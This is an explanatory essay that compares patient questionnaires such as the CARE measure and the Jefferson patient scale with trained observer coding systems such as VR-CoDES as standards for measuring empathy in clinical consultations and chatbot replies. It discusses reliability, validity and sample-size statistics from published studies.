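# Patient-reported empathy questionnaires as a standard for chatbot empathy, compared with trained observer coding

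## What it means to measure empathy in a consultation or a chat

Clinical empathy is a health professional's ability to understand what a patient is going through, convey that understanding, and act on it in a way that helps. The three main ways to measure it are to have clinicians rate themselves, have patients fill in a questionnaire about the clinician after the consultation, or have trained observers score a recording. People now bring medical worries to chatbots too, and anyone assessing the empathy of a chatbot's replies has to choose a measure. It is an open question whether patient questionnaires can serve as the standard for chatbots in place of trained observers.

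For example, a woman writes to her clinic late one evening that a scan showed a spot on her lung, that her father died of lung cancer, and that she cannot sleep. Her doctor replies that it makes sense that this keeps her awake after what happened to her father. The doctor adds that most small spots turn out to be harmless, that a second scan in three months will show whether this one has grown, and that she can ring before then if the worry gets worse.

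The doctor, the patient, a trained observer or a proxy rater could score that reply for empathy. The trained observer could classify each sentence by written definitions and count the sentences in each class (observer coding), or give the whole reply a mark by written criteria (observer rating). A proxy rater is someone with no part in the exchange who reads it, imagines being the patient, and says how the reply comes across.

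### What each rater can see

Clinical researchers usually divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is the ability to understand another person's state of mind from their point of view. Affective empathy is an emotional response to what the other person feels. *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of clinical empathy, includes everything from sympathy to personal distress in this category. Behavioural empathy is what the clinician says and does to convey their understanding and reassure the patient.

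Definitions of empathy differ mostly in how much feeling they require. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a nationwide study of medical students, uses a predominantly cognitive definition: understanding the patient's suffering rather than feeling it, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. Bennett-Weston, Maltby and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)*, use six components that an earlier review drew from existing definitions: exploring, understanding, checking that understanding with the patient, feeling, therapeutic action, and maintaining boundaries. A doctor who understands a patient's fear, tells her so, wants to help and feels nothing would fully meet the Jefferson definition but miss one of RATE's six components, feeling.

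The four raters have very unequal access to these parts.

| Rater | Feeling | Understanding | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Knows it from the inside | Knows what they took the worry to be, but not whether they were right | Knows what they meant to convey, but not how it came across |
| Patient | Has to infer it | Can check it against the real worry | Is on the receiving end |
| Trained observer | Has to infer it | Can check it only against what the patient said | Sees what the record holds, and can compare it with many other exchanges |
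| Proxy rater | Has to infer it | Has to guess the real worry | Sees what the record holds, and imagines receiving it |

If the woman's worst fear is about who would look after her son, and she left it out of her message, an observer would still see that the reply acknowledges an emotion, gives a reason for it and makes a concrete offer of help, and would rate it well. The doctor would probably agree. Only the patient would know that the reply didn't address her worst fear. But she doesn't know how the same doctor answers other frightened people, or how other doctors would have answered her.

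If a chatbot gives the same reply as a clinician, word for word, no score of that reply can show whether any feeling lies behind it. Researchers can still measure expressed empathy, meaning what the reply contains, and perceived empathy, meaning what the recipient takes from it. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* treats clinical empathy as mainly understanding and acknowledging an emotional state, communicating that back and acting on it, rather than sharing the emotion, so a measure that leaves out feeling loses less than it might seem to. On any definition that requires feeling, however, a chatbot's high score covers only part of empathy.

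### Ground truth, reliability, validity and correlation

Calling one of these scores the standard means treating it as ground truth, the measurement taken as correct and used to check other measurements or systems. A biopsy can serve as ground truth for a spot on the lung, but empathy has no comparable test. Röttele, Schlett and colleagues (2021) state in *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* that physician-patient communication in general has no gold standard. A candidate standard is therefore usually judged by its reliability and validity.

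Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated, from 0 to 1. If the scores of a hundred doctors have a reliability of 0.8, four fifths of the variation reflects real differences between the doctors. The rest is noise, such as patients' moods, mistakes in filling in the form, or which patients came that day. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise. Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often quote as reliability, measures only whether the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together. It can be very high even when two patients of the same doctor disagree completely.

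A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that gives the same reading every morning is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height. Researchers usually argue for validity indirectly. Bennett-Weston and colleagues, for instance, had 521 patients answer a new one-question empathy scale alongside the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy), a ten-item patient questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. The text version of their scale correlated at 0.84 with the CARE measure and at only 0.14 with a question about clinical neutrality, which ought to be unrelated. That is decent evidence that the new scale and the CARE measure measure the same thing. It doesn't show that they measure empathy, because that would also require the CARE measure to be valid.

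The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line, 0 when knowing one gives no help in predicting the other along such a line, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. It ignores level entirely, which matters more than it may seem. Here are three invented raters scoring the same five replies out of 10:

| Reply | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
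|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Rater B scores every reply three points lower than rater A, so their correlation is exactly 1, and anyone choosing the best reply could use either rater's scores. Raters A and C have the same average score but a correlation of 0, so they agree only on how good the replies are overall.

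Studies often report only average scores. In *Assessing shared decision-making*, medical students held 120 practice consultations with simulated patients, people trained to play a patient. On average, the students rated their own empathy 8.5, the simulated patients rated it 8.0, and faculty observers rated it 8.3. The three groups could have produced such similar averages whether they agreed almost perfectly about which students did well or didn't agree at all.

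Bennett-Weston and colleagues call correlations below 0.30 negligible and cite 0.70 as the benchmark for concluding that two scales measure the same construct. However, measurement error limits how high a correlation can be expected to get. If two instruments measure exactly the same thing with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the expected correlation between them is the square root of 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.75. A middling correlation can therefore mean that the instruments measure two different constructs or that they measure one construct badly, and readers need the reliabilities to tell which.

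### Why the clinician's own report is not a candidate

Much empathy research has relied on doctors' reports of their own empathy. One argument for this is that the doctor is the only one of the four with direct access to what the doctor felt and intended. If these reports tracked what patients experience, they would also be a cheap substitute for asking patients.

Physicians' ratings of their own empathy do not track their patients' ratings. Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, recruited 51 physicians and 945 of their patients at one medical centre in Brazil. The physicians rated themselves on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy. The patients, between 18 and 25 for each physician, filled in the CARE measure and the Jefferson patient scale, a five-item questionnaire scored from 5 to 35. The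 correlation between a physician's total self-rating and the average CARE score from that physician's patients was 0.01. With the Jefferson patient scale it was 0.23, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample of physicians is small, so by the standard formula a true correlation with the CARE measure of up to about 0.28 would fit the data, but even that would count as negligible.

The same group then studied younger doctors. In *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* (2019), Bernardo, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues surveyed 86 final-year students and residents at three Brazilian teaching hospitals, along with 566 patients. The total self-rating correlated at 0.20 with the CARE measure and at 0.15 with the Jefferson patient scale, but neither correlation was significant. A weak relation is harder to rule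 out here, partly because some trainees' patient scores were averaged over as few as three patients.

Each study found one significant link between part of a self-rating questionnaire and a patient scale, but neither link looks solid. Perspective taking was linked to the Jefferson patient scale among the experienced physicians (0.30), but the figure for the trainees was 0.01. Compassionate care was linked to the same scale among the trainees (0.24), but the figure for the experienced physicians was 0.07. Each study tested 18 such pairs at a 5% threshold, so chance alone would produce about one significant link per study.

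A larger survey from New Zealand had a similar result. The University of Auckland's *Doctors' self-rated care not necessarily appreciated* (2025) reports that the health psychologist Nathan Consedine and colleagues asked more than a thousand patients about their experience of compassion, then surveyed over 200 of their GPs. They found no systematic link between how compassionate the GPs considered themselves and how cared for their patients felt.

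Comparing doctors' self-reports with patients' ratings may be unfair to the doctors, because self-report questionnaires mostly ask about a person's general disposition (one widely used item reads "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen"), whereas patients describe a particular visit. Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020) removed that difference in *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*. After each of 41 consultations with women who had incurable breast cancer, they asked the patient and the oncologist to rate how much empathy the oncologist had shown in that conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings still differed, averaging 85.5 for patients and 61.9 for oncologists, with a correlation of 0.12.

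Röttele and colleagues cite a similar figure from wider research on communication, a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results. Physicians' and patients' ratings of shared decision-making correlated at 0.15 across six studies (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.21), which means that one rating accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Shared decision-making overlaps with empathy but is not the same thing. The physicians in those studies gave higher scores than the patients did, while the oncologists gave lower ones, so no fixed correction would turn a clinician's score into a patient's.

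Röttele and colleagues analysed the sources of variation in communication ratings from 32 German GPs and 252 patients with back pain. Differences between physicians that held up regardless of who was rating or which aspect of communication they rated accounted for 1% of the variation. Another 16.3% came from particular physicians rating themselves higher or lower than their patients did, and 32.7% from doctors and patients generally scoring the aspects differently. The 1% is very small even allowing for the design, which probably exaggerates the gap between doctors' and patients' ratings because each GP gave one overall rating for all the enrolled patients while each patient rated a single visit.

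It would be a mistake to drop clinicians' self-ratings merely because patients contradict them, since disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. The same argument could be used to drop patients or observers, depending on whom one trusted. The better reasons are that clinicians rating themselves have a stake in the answer and an idea of what it should be. Surchat, Carrard and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of physician empathy on patient outcomes*, found that female physicians in Switzerland rated their own empathic concern higher than male physicians did (4.27 against 3.93 out of 5), while observers who scored their recorded consultations found no significant difference. The most likely explanation, which Surchat and colleagues favour, is that the self-ratings partly follow gender stereotypes, although they acknowledge that routine consultations may have offered too few opportunities for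 a difference to show.

The cancer patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious and less distressed after the consultation, while the oncologists' own empathy scores had no detectable relation to either outcome. This comparison somewhat favours the patients' scores, because the same person supplied both the empathy score and the anxiety score.

*Do Physicians CARE?* (Rosa, Ávila and colleagues, 2026) adapts the CARE measure so that doctors can rate their own empathy. It describes self-reported and patient-reported empathy as related but distinct, and presents the self-report as a way to expose gaps between the two, not as a replacement for the patient's version. That seems right for doctors, who can learn from such a gap. One can also prompt a chatbot to rate its own empathy, but the rating lacks even this use because it is just more output from the system under test.

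Proxy raters stand in for the patient, so they don't provide an independent standard either. Their scores are only as good as their ability to represent the patient. That leaves the patient and the trained observer, and there are three views of how their ratings relate. The first is that empathy in care exists for the patient's sake, so the patient's report is the standard and an observer who contradicts it has missed something. The second makes observer coding the standard, because observers apply the same written definitions to every exchange, while patients may be grateful, loyal or easily pleased. The third is that the two methods measure different things and neither can replace the other. On this view, a chatbot could score high with its users and low with coders without either group being wrong.

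## The case for asking the patient: the CARE measure and the Jefferson patient scale

A doctor can fully understand a patient's fear and still leave her feeling unheard. If the patient's report is the standard, that doctor's empathy has failed, however well the conversation reads in a transcript.

The argument draws on the definition behind the CARE measure, which Stewart Mercer, a Scottish GP and researcher, developed with colleagues to measure what they call relational empathy. *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015), a study Mercer worked on, defines it as the ability to "understand the patient's situation, perspective and feelings", to "communicate that understanding and check its accuracy", and to "act on that understanding with the patient in a helpful (therapeutic) way".

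The patient is well placed to judge all three. She knows what she was worried about and whether the doctor conveyed an understanding of it to her. Whether the doctor's action helped depends at least partly on what she needed.

Matsuhisa, Takahashi and colleagues (2018), in *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, another study Mercer co-wrote, hold that it is "ultimately the patient's perception of empathy" that decides whether an encounter works between the two people in it. They also argue that doctors' ideas of empathy change with experience and shape both self-ratings and observers' ratings. Mercer (2020), in *Measuring and Enhancing Empathic, Patient-Centred Care*, adds that observer methods take so much time that hardly anyone uses them outside research, while a GP can collect fifty patient questionnaires without much trouble.

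Of the three abilities, patients can best judge how empathy comes across, because they know whether they felt understood. They can usually tell whether the doctor did understand them too, but only if he says back what he took the worry to be, because a warm manner can hide a misreading. They are much weaker judges of whether the help was any good, since a patient can go home delighted with an antibiotic she didn't need.

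### How the CARE measure works

If patients' perceptions are the standard, patients should help choose the questions. To develop the CARE measure, published in 2004, Mercer and colleagues reviewed existing questionnaires, interviewed patients, and revised the items in several rounds in response to patients' comments. They worked in both affluent and deprived areas because they wanted wording that would be meaningful to patients of any social class.

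The form, which Mercer (2004), in *The CARE Measure*, reproduces with its scoring rules, covers "today's consultation" only. The patient grades the doctor on ten items as poor (1 point), fair (2), good (3), very good (4) or excellent (5), or ticks "does not apply". A short explanation under each item describes good and bad performance. Suppose the woman with the spot on her lung sees her doctor in person after the second scan and fills in the form like this:

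| What she grades | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Putting her at ease, with warmth and respect | Excellent | 5 |
| 2. Letting her tell her story without interrupting | Very good | 4 |
| 3. Listening closely, without looking at notes or a screen | Excellent | 5 |
| 4. Taking an interest in her life, not only her illness | Very good | 4 |
| 5. Understanding her concerns and showing it | Good | 3 |
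| 6. Showing care and compassion | Excellent | 5 |
| 7. Being positive while staying honest | Very good | 4 |
| 8. Explaining clearly and answering her questions | Excellent | 5 |
| 9. Helping her take control of her health | Does not apply | – |
| 10. Making a plan together with her | Very good | 4 |

Her nine answers add up to 39, an average of 4.33. The scorer uses that average for the missing answer, which gives a total of 43.3 out of 50. Mercer allows this for up to two missing or "does not apply" answers and discards any form with more. She gave her lowest mark for understanding her concerns, because the doctor still hasn't learned that she worries most about her son. That mark lowers the total by only two points, because the item closest to the core of most definitions of empathy has the same weight as each of the other nine.

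### Whether the questions suit the consultation

Mercer and four colleagues reported the first large test in *Relevance and practical use of the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure* (2005). The test covered 3,044 patients of 26 GPs in the west of Scotland; 16 of the GPs worked in very deprived areas and 10 in affluent ones. Seventy-six percent of the patients rated the measure as very important to that day's consultation, and only 3.1% found that more than two items did not apply. Older patients, distressed patients and those with long-standing illness or psychosocial problems rated it more important than others did.

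Average scores did not depend on deprivation, gender, the reason for the visit, chronic illness or emotional distress. This makes the measure fairer, because a doctor in a poor district could otherwise score lower merely for having different patients. The doctors were volunteers, though. *Patient enablement requires physician empathy* (Mercer, Jani and colleagues, 2012), which analyses the same survey, reports that 26 of the 70 practices approached took part, each nominating one GP, and that 70% of patients responded. GPs with poor manners may well have been rare in the sample.

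The questions suit some consultations less well. Bikker and colleagues gave the form to 774 patients of 17 Scottish nurses, who mostly carry out routine reviews of a single chronic disease. Nearly 10% of patients left three or more items blank or marked them as not applicable, enough for the form to be discarded under the standard rule. About 15% said the item on taking control did not apply, and about 20% said the same of the item on making a plan.

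*Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* (Sweeney, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compared 369 patients who had spoken to a GP by phone with 654 who had gone in person. Of the phone patients, 13.8% answered that "Really listening" did not apply, against 0.8% of those seen in person. Sweeney and colleagues suggest that callers either took listening for granted or couldn't judge it without seeing the doctor. The second explanation fits the form's wording, since its example of bad listening is looking at the notes or computer, which a caller can't see.

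Some evidence also suggests that the scores reflect doctors' skill. Mercer, Fung and colleagues (2011), in *The Chinese-version of the CARE Measure reliably differentiates between doctors*, collected forms from 984 patients of 20 primary care doctors in Hong Kong. Doctors with no training in family medicine averaged 29.9, basic trainees averaged 33.9, and doctors who had passed the fellowship exam scored highest. Scores had a correlation of 0.49 with level of training. That figure is imprecise with only 20 doctors, but a positive correlation is what one would expect if patients were noticing something that training improves. Together, the patient's general health, how well the patient knew the doctor, the length of the visit and whether the problem was new explained only about 8% of the variation in scores.

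### How the Jefferson patient scale differs

The Jefferson patient scale is half as long. Patients rate five statements, listed in *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance* (Hojat, Louis and colleagues, 2010), from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, the statements are that the doctor understands the patient's feelings and concerns, is an understanding person, seems concerned about the patient and their family, asks about the patient's daily life, and can see things as the patient sees them.

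Patients use the CARE form to rate one consultation, while the Jefferson statements describe "my doctor" in general. Hojat and colleagues mailed the Jefferson scale to patients who had seen the named physician at least twice in three years, so the answers describe a relationship rather than a single visit. Patients rate how good the doctor was at each item on the CARE form, while on the Jefferson scale they say whether a description fits. The Jefferson scale has no items on explaining, staying positive or planning, which reflects the narrower, mostly cognitive definition of empathy behind the Jefferson scales. Because that definition includes communicating one's understanding, Hojat and colleagues infer that patients need to perceive a doctor's empathy to benefit fully from it.

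Hojat and colleagues received 535 usable forms, from only 20% of the patients they wrote to. They acknowledge that patients who like their doctor are more likely to reply.

### Ten answers or one impression

Both questionnaires have very high internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely items rise and fall together, was 0.98 for the Jefferson patient scale, 0.97 for the CARE measure with nurses and 0.98 in both of Sweeney's groups. By the standard formula, an alpha of 0.97 over ten items implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between items. An alpha of 0.98 over the five Jefferson items implies an average of about 0.91.

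Factor analysis gives a similar result. It estimates how many separate things a set of answers reflects and how strongly each item is tied to each of them (its loading, which here works like a correlation). A single factor accounted for 84% of the variation in the Jefferson answers and for 84% to 87% in Sweeney's CARE answers. Translated versions don't always show the same pattern. Hanževački, Jakovina and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of the Croatian version of Consultation and Relational Empathy*, found two factors in the answers of 568 patients. Together these explained only 43.6% of the variation, and alpha was 0.77. In *Physicians' Self-Assessed Empathy and Patients' Perceptions of Physicians' Empathy*, a Greek validation of the Jefferson patient scale, the loadings ran from 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 in the American study. The item on whether the doctor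 is understanding had the lowest loading in Greek but one of the highest in English.

A single strong factor justifies adding the items into one score, but it doesn't show that the factor is empathy. Patients who like a doctor may rate every item highly without considering each one separately. This halo effect would produce the same statistics.

The correlations with satisfaction make this a serious worry for the Jefferson patient scale. Its total correlated at 0.93 with a ten-item questionnaire on satisfaction with the doctor. Its item on whether the doctor is understanding correlated at 0.95 with satisfaction, slightly more than with the scale's own total (0.93). Hojat and colleagues take these figures as evidence of validity, since empathy ought to please patients. But a correlation of 0.93 means the two scores share about 86% of their variation, so in this sample the Jefferson patient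 scale measured little that a satisfaction questionnaire would not.

Similarly, patients over 50 whose doctor had recommended a colonoscopy rated the doctor's empathy at 30.8 out of 35, compared with 24.7 among those whose doctor hadn't. Perhaps patients take such advice as a sign of concern for their future, as Hojat and colleagues think. General approval of a thorough doctor could also raise ratings on the empathy items.

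The CARE measure looks more distinct from satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.54 among the nurses' patients, but two features of the study lowered that correlation. Bikker and colleagues measured satisfaction with a single question, which has more measurement error than ten questions, and nearly half of the CARE scores were at the maximum, which left little variation.

Bikker and colleagues also measured enablement, meaning how much more able patients feel to understand and cope with their illness after the visit. Its correlation with the CARE measure was only 0.19. They had predicted that the CARE measure would correlate less with enablement than with satisfaction, because they regard enablement as a different construct.

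Among GPs' patients the link looks stronger. In Sweeney's study, the odds of good enablement were about six times as high in the top third of CARE scores as in the bottom third, both by phone and in person. In the survey of 3,044 patients, 82 reached the highest possible enablement score. None had given their GP a CARE score in the lowest quarter, and 52 had given one in the highest. Mercer and colleagues concluded that empathy is a prerequisite for enablement. That can be true even where the overall correlation is low, because an empathic consultation may still fail to enable the patient for other reasons, such as several chronic illnesses. But patients rated both their doctor and their own enablement on the same questionnaire, so a good mood or a liking for the doctor could have raised both scores.

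### How many patients it takes to judge one clinician

One patient's score is a poor measure of a doctor in general, because patients of the same doctor give very different scores. The number of patients needed for a reliable average depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between doctors. The ICC is also the reliability of a single patient's score as a measure of the doctor.

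Thomas, Shenod and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy In Practice*, had five patients of each of 40 physicians at a South Indian teaching hospital fill in the Jefferson patient scale. The variance between physicians was 1.42 and the variance between patients of the same physician was 20.08. The ICC is therefore 1.42 / (1.42 + 20.08), or 0.066. The reliability of an average over n patients is

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

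and solving for n at a reliability of 0.8, the usual requirement for decisions that matter to someone's career, gives

n = 0.8 × (1 − 0.066) / (0.2 × 0.066) ≈ 57 patients.

With five patients each, the study's own averages had a reliability of only about 0.26. The ICC is also a rough estimate. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with any true value from zero to about 0.18, and at 0.18 about 18 patients would be enough. Some of the noise may come from translation, since patients who didn't speak English heard the questions through an interpreter.

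Still, 57 is close to the 50 that Mercer and colleagues recommended for the CARE measure in 2005. Matsuhisa and colleagues explain that 50 was the most patients any of the Scottish GPs needed, not the average. In their own sample of nine doctors at a clinic in Nagoya, Japan, the maximum was 53, and 38 were enough on average. The CARE Measure website lets clinicians compare their results with others' once they have 25 patients, which gives a reliability of about 0.72 on the Nagoya figures.

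Roberts, Campbell and colleagues, who had not worked on either questionnaire, found a similar result in a much larger study, *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care* (2014). They analysed 7,721 patients' ratings of how well 105 English GPs communicated, collected with questions based on a national survey. Differences between doctors accounted for 6.4% of the variation and differences between practices for another 1.8%. The remaining 92% came from differences between patients of the same doctor or from error.

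| Who was rated | Questionnaire | Reliability of one patient's score | Patients needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 physicians, South India (Thomas and colleagues) | Jefferson patient scale | 0.07 | 57 |
| 9 GPs, Nagoya (Matsuhisa and colleagues) | CARE measure | 0.10 | 38 |
| 105 GPs, England (Roberts and colleagues) | Communication questions | 0.08 | 46 |
| 20 doctors, Hong Kong (Mercer and colleagues) | CARE measure | About 0.2 | 15 |
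| 17 nurses, Scotland (Bikker and colleagues) | CARE measure | 0.02 | About 160 |

The figure for the nurses follows from the reliabilities that Bikker and colleagues report, 0.60 with 60 patients and 0.71 with 100. The same questionnaire needed ten times as many patients in Scotland as in Hong Kong, mainly because the nurses' average scores were so close. They ranged from 42.6 to 47.9, while the Hong Kong doctors' ranged from 24.1 to 45.9. The number of patients needed to make the CARE measure reliable therefore depends on how much the clinicians differ.

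Comparing chatbots using ratings of single conversations also takes many users. Suppose users' scores for one chatbot vary as much as patients' scores for one doctor did in Nagoya, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. If one user gives chatbot A 45 out of 50 and another gives chatbot B 35, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 23 points either way, so the two scores are very weak evidence about which chatbot is better. With 50 users each, the margin falls to about 3 points. Getting it down to 1 point takes about 500 users each, which is easy for a popular chatbot to reach but too many for a small study.

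Averaging users' scores can't show whether a chatbot handled one particular conversation well, because each conversation has only one user, though any number of observers can read the transcript. How informative that user's score is depends on why patients of the same doctor give different scores. Some patients grade more generously than others, but doctors also do better with some patients than with others, and this second kind of variation reflects real differences between consultations. Thomas and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and describe perceived empathy as situational and relational. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because each patient rated only one physician.

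Mercer (2007), in *Reliability of the CARE Measure*, mentions unpublished work in which patients' scores correlated at 0.7 with their scores a month later. If that result holds up, passing mood doesn't explain most of a patient's score. But a patient who habitually grades generously would give equally stable scores. Researchers could separate generous grading from real differences between clinicians by having the same people rate several clinicians. This is hard to arrange in a clinic but easy with chatbots, because one person can talk to several in random order. Comparing each person's own scores then removes the effect of generous or harsh grading.

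### Whether the CARE measure is too broad

The last four of the ten CARE items cover staying positive, explaining clearly, helping the patient take control and making a plan. These are all part of a good consultation, but less obviously part of empathy. The total doesn't show how a doctor scored on each item. A doctor rated "good" on the first six items and "excellent" on the last four scores 38. A doctor rated "excellent" on the first six and "fair" on the last four also scores 38, though most people would call the second doctor more empathic.

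Mercer's reply relies on the third part of the definition, acting on the understanding together with the patient. A doctor who tells the woman that her fear makes sense, but not when the next scan is or what it will show, has understood her without giving her anything she can act on. The form's explanations of two items support this reading. Under planning, the patient grades whether the doctor involved her as much as she wanted, and under taking control, whether the doctor encouraged her instead of lecturing. A doctor can't do either well without paying attention to the person. The reply is less convincing for the item on clear explanation, since a patient could give much of that mark for a well-written leaflet.

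Among the nurses' patients, the items on control and planning loaded strongly on the same factor as the rest, at 0.94 and 0.89. But AlFaris, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *An Outpatient Cross-Sectional Study of Physicians' Empathy From the Patients' Perspective*, found a loading of only 0.58 for planning among 144 patients in Riyadh, and alpha rose from 0.926 to 0.937 when they left that item out. Even the high loadings could come from a halo effect. The case for the broad version therefore rests on how empathy is defined rather than on these statistics, and anyone who defines it as only understanding and concern has good reason to look at the items separately before comparing totals.

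The Jefferson patient scale is a narrower alternative to the CARE measure, since its five statements leave out explaining and planning. Patients can easily fill in both, as they did for Bernardo and colleagues. But the Jefferson scores were almost interchangeable with satisfaction scores, so asking patients narrower questions does not necessarily produce narrower judgements.

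## The case for trained observers: how empathy is coded and rated

If the woman with the spot on her lung gives her doctor 43 out of 50 on the CARE form, the doctor learns that the visit went fairly well, but not which remark made her feel understood or which one stopped her from saying more. A trained observer with a recording can point to both. If a second observer disagrees, the two can replay the moment and discuss whether the written rule applies, but nobody can review the patient's score this way.

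Bylund and Makoul (2002), in *Empathic communication and gender in the physician–patient encounter*, make a similar case for coding. Patients who rate a visit afterwards may not remember how the doctor answered a particular remark, and they may not all mean the same thing by empathy. Coders who have shown that they agree are at least applying the same definition. Bylund and Makoul add that codes help teachers. This seems right, because a student can practise a particular kind of reply but can't do much with a low score alone.

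Observers also have less reason than patients to rate a doctor generously, since they don't depend on the doctor for future care and haven't just heard good news about their own health. Researchers can hide information that might sway them. In Xiao, Imel and colleagues' *Rate My Therapist* (2015), a study of drug and alcohol counselling, raters didn't know which counsellor they were hearing or whether the session came before or after training. When replies are written, researchers can also hide whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, which a chatbot's users normally know.

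Text chats also suit observer coding because the transcript contains everything the user and the chatbot received from each other, whereas a video of a medical consultation may miss a glance or a hand on the arm. The coder still can't see what the user thought but didn't type.

### Coding each emotional moment: the Verona system

An international network of communication researchers developed the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES) because earlier systems defined hints of distress differently. In *Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES)*, Del Piccolo, Finset and colleagues (2017) explain that the system codes short sequences instead of whole visits because emotional moments are rare. A review they cite found that adult patients voice between one and seven worries or unpleasant emotions per consultation. One badly timed interruption can silence a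 patient, and an average over the whole visit would hide it.

The coder begins by finding every place where the patient expresses an unpleasant emotion or hints at one. A clear statement of a current or recent emotion, such as "I am quite frightened", is a concern. A hint is a cue, and the manual distinguishes seven kinds:

- vague words for a feeling ("I feel so so")
- verbal hints such as metaphors, emphasis or unusual descriptions of a symptom
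- bodily or mental signs of distress, such as lost sleep or poor concentration
- neutral mentions of a stressful event or circumstance that stand out from the rest of the story
- a neutral remark that the patient repeats without prompting
- crying, sighing and other non-verbal signs
- a clearly stated emotion that is more than a month old or has no date

Cues and concerns can be very hard to tell apart. Zhou, Collinson and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*, report that their two coders disagreed mainly about whether a remark was a concern or a vague cue. For example, they class "I'm quite frustrated by it" as a concern but a patient's "kind of embarrassed" as only a cue.

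Next the coder decides whether the clinician's immediate reply is explicit, meaning that it refers to the cue or concern by repeating it, using a synonym or pointing back to it with a pronoun. The coder then decides whether the reply gives the patient room to say more about the matter ("provide space" in the manual) or limits the room to do so ("reduce space"). These two separate decisions give four combinations, which the manual divides into 17 categories.

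| | Makes room | Closes room |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Acknowledges or explores the content or the feeling, or empathises with the feeling | Switches the subject, postpones it, blocks it, or gives information or advice |
| Not explicit | Stays silent, murmurs "mm-hmm", acknowledges in general terms, invites the patient to go on, or shows implicit empathy | Ignores the remark, shuts it down, or gives information or advice |

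A doctor who says "I know you're worried about the result, but we'll discuss that next time" mentions the worry explicitly but closes off discussion of it. Waiting quietly makes room for the patient to talk without mentioning the worry. Del Piccolo and colleagues report that in psychiatric consultations, patients' hints were more likely to turn into openly stated concerns after the psychiatrist had made room for them.

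Zhou and colleagues used the system to code consultations between 40 medical students and a simulated patient with irritable bowel syndrome. They found 354 cues and concerns, about nine per consultation, and the students let the patient say more after 62% of them. That figure was 79% for vague cues but only 28% for cues about tiredness, concentration and other signs of distress. The 28% is rough because it is based on only 18 cues. Still, it gives a teacher something specific to work on, which the patients could hardly have supplied on a questionnaire.

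The VR-CoDES manual treats no category as good or bad in itself, which complicates using the system as a standard for empathy. Del Piccolo and colleagues give the example of a patient in palliative care who asks whether the doctor can do anything more. Information or simple respect may serve that patient better than an explicit remark about feelings. The codes therefore describe what happened, and a researcher who wants an empathy score has to decide which categories count as empathic.

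In *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) coded practice examinations of 56 medical students in Geneva. They counted four categories as verbal empathy: general acknowledgement, implicit empathy, explicit acknowledgement of a feeling, and explicit empathy with it. They did not count questions that explore a feeling, so a student who asked "What frightens you most?" would have received no credit for it, although that may well be the most useful thing to ask a frightened person.

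### Grading the reply: the Empathic Communication Coding System

Bylund and Makoul included the value judgement in their coding system. Coders look for empathic opportunities, which begin when a patient clearly and directly states an emotion, progress (such as having started to exercise) or a challenge (such as no longer having the energy for work). They then grade the doctor's response by level.

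| Level | Name | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shared feeling or experience | Says that they feel the same or have been through something similar |
| 4 | Confirmation | Treats the feeling, progress or difficulty as legitimate, for instance by congratulating the patient |
| 3 | Acknowledgement | Addresses the central issue by restating it, asking about it, advising or offering help |
| 2 | Implicit recognition | Responds to a side issue |
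| 1 | Perfunctory recognition | Says "uh-huh" while busy with something else |
| 0 | Denial | Ignores or contradicts the patient |

The system leaves out hints. Bylund and Makoul reason that a doctor who doesn't respond to plain statements is unlikely to respond to subtle ones. That is probably true, but a doctor who answers plain statements well may still miss hints.

The order of the levels comes partly from theories of comforting and politeness and partly from patients. Bylund and Makoul asked 42 patients what a doctor might say or do to show empathy. They also had simulated patients rate 145 medical students' responses to a remark about quitting smoking, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average ratings were 4.40 for responses at level 3, 5.42 for level 4 and 5.77 for level 5. Only one student's response fell below level 3, so these ratings provide almost no evidence about the lower half of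 the coding scale.

It also means that the system is less independent of patients than the case for observers suggests. If patients had found the level 3 responses warmer than the level 5 ones, Bylund and Makoul would have had to rethink the order. A coding system unconnected to what patients find empathic would be hard to defend, but if its ranking comes from patients, it is hard to argue that it should overrule them about what empathy is. It can still be argued that the system applies patients' general view more consistently than any one patient would.

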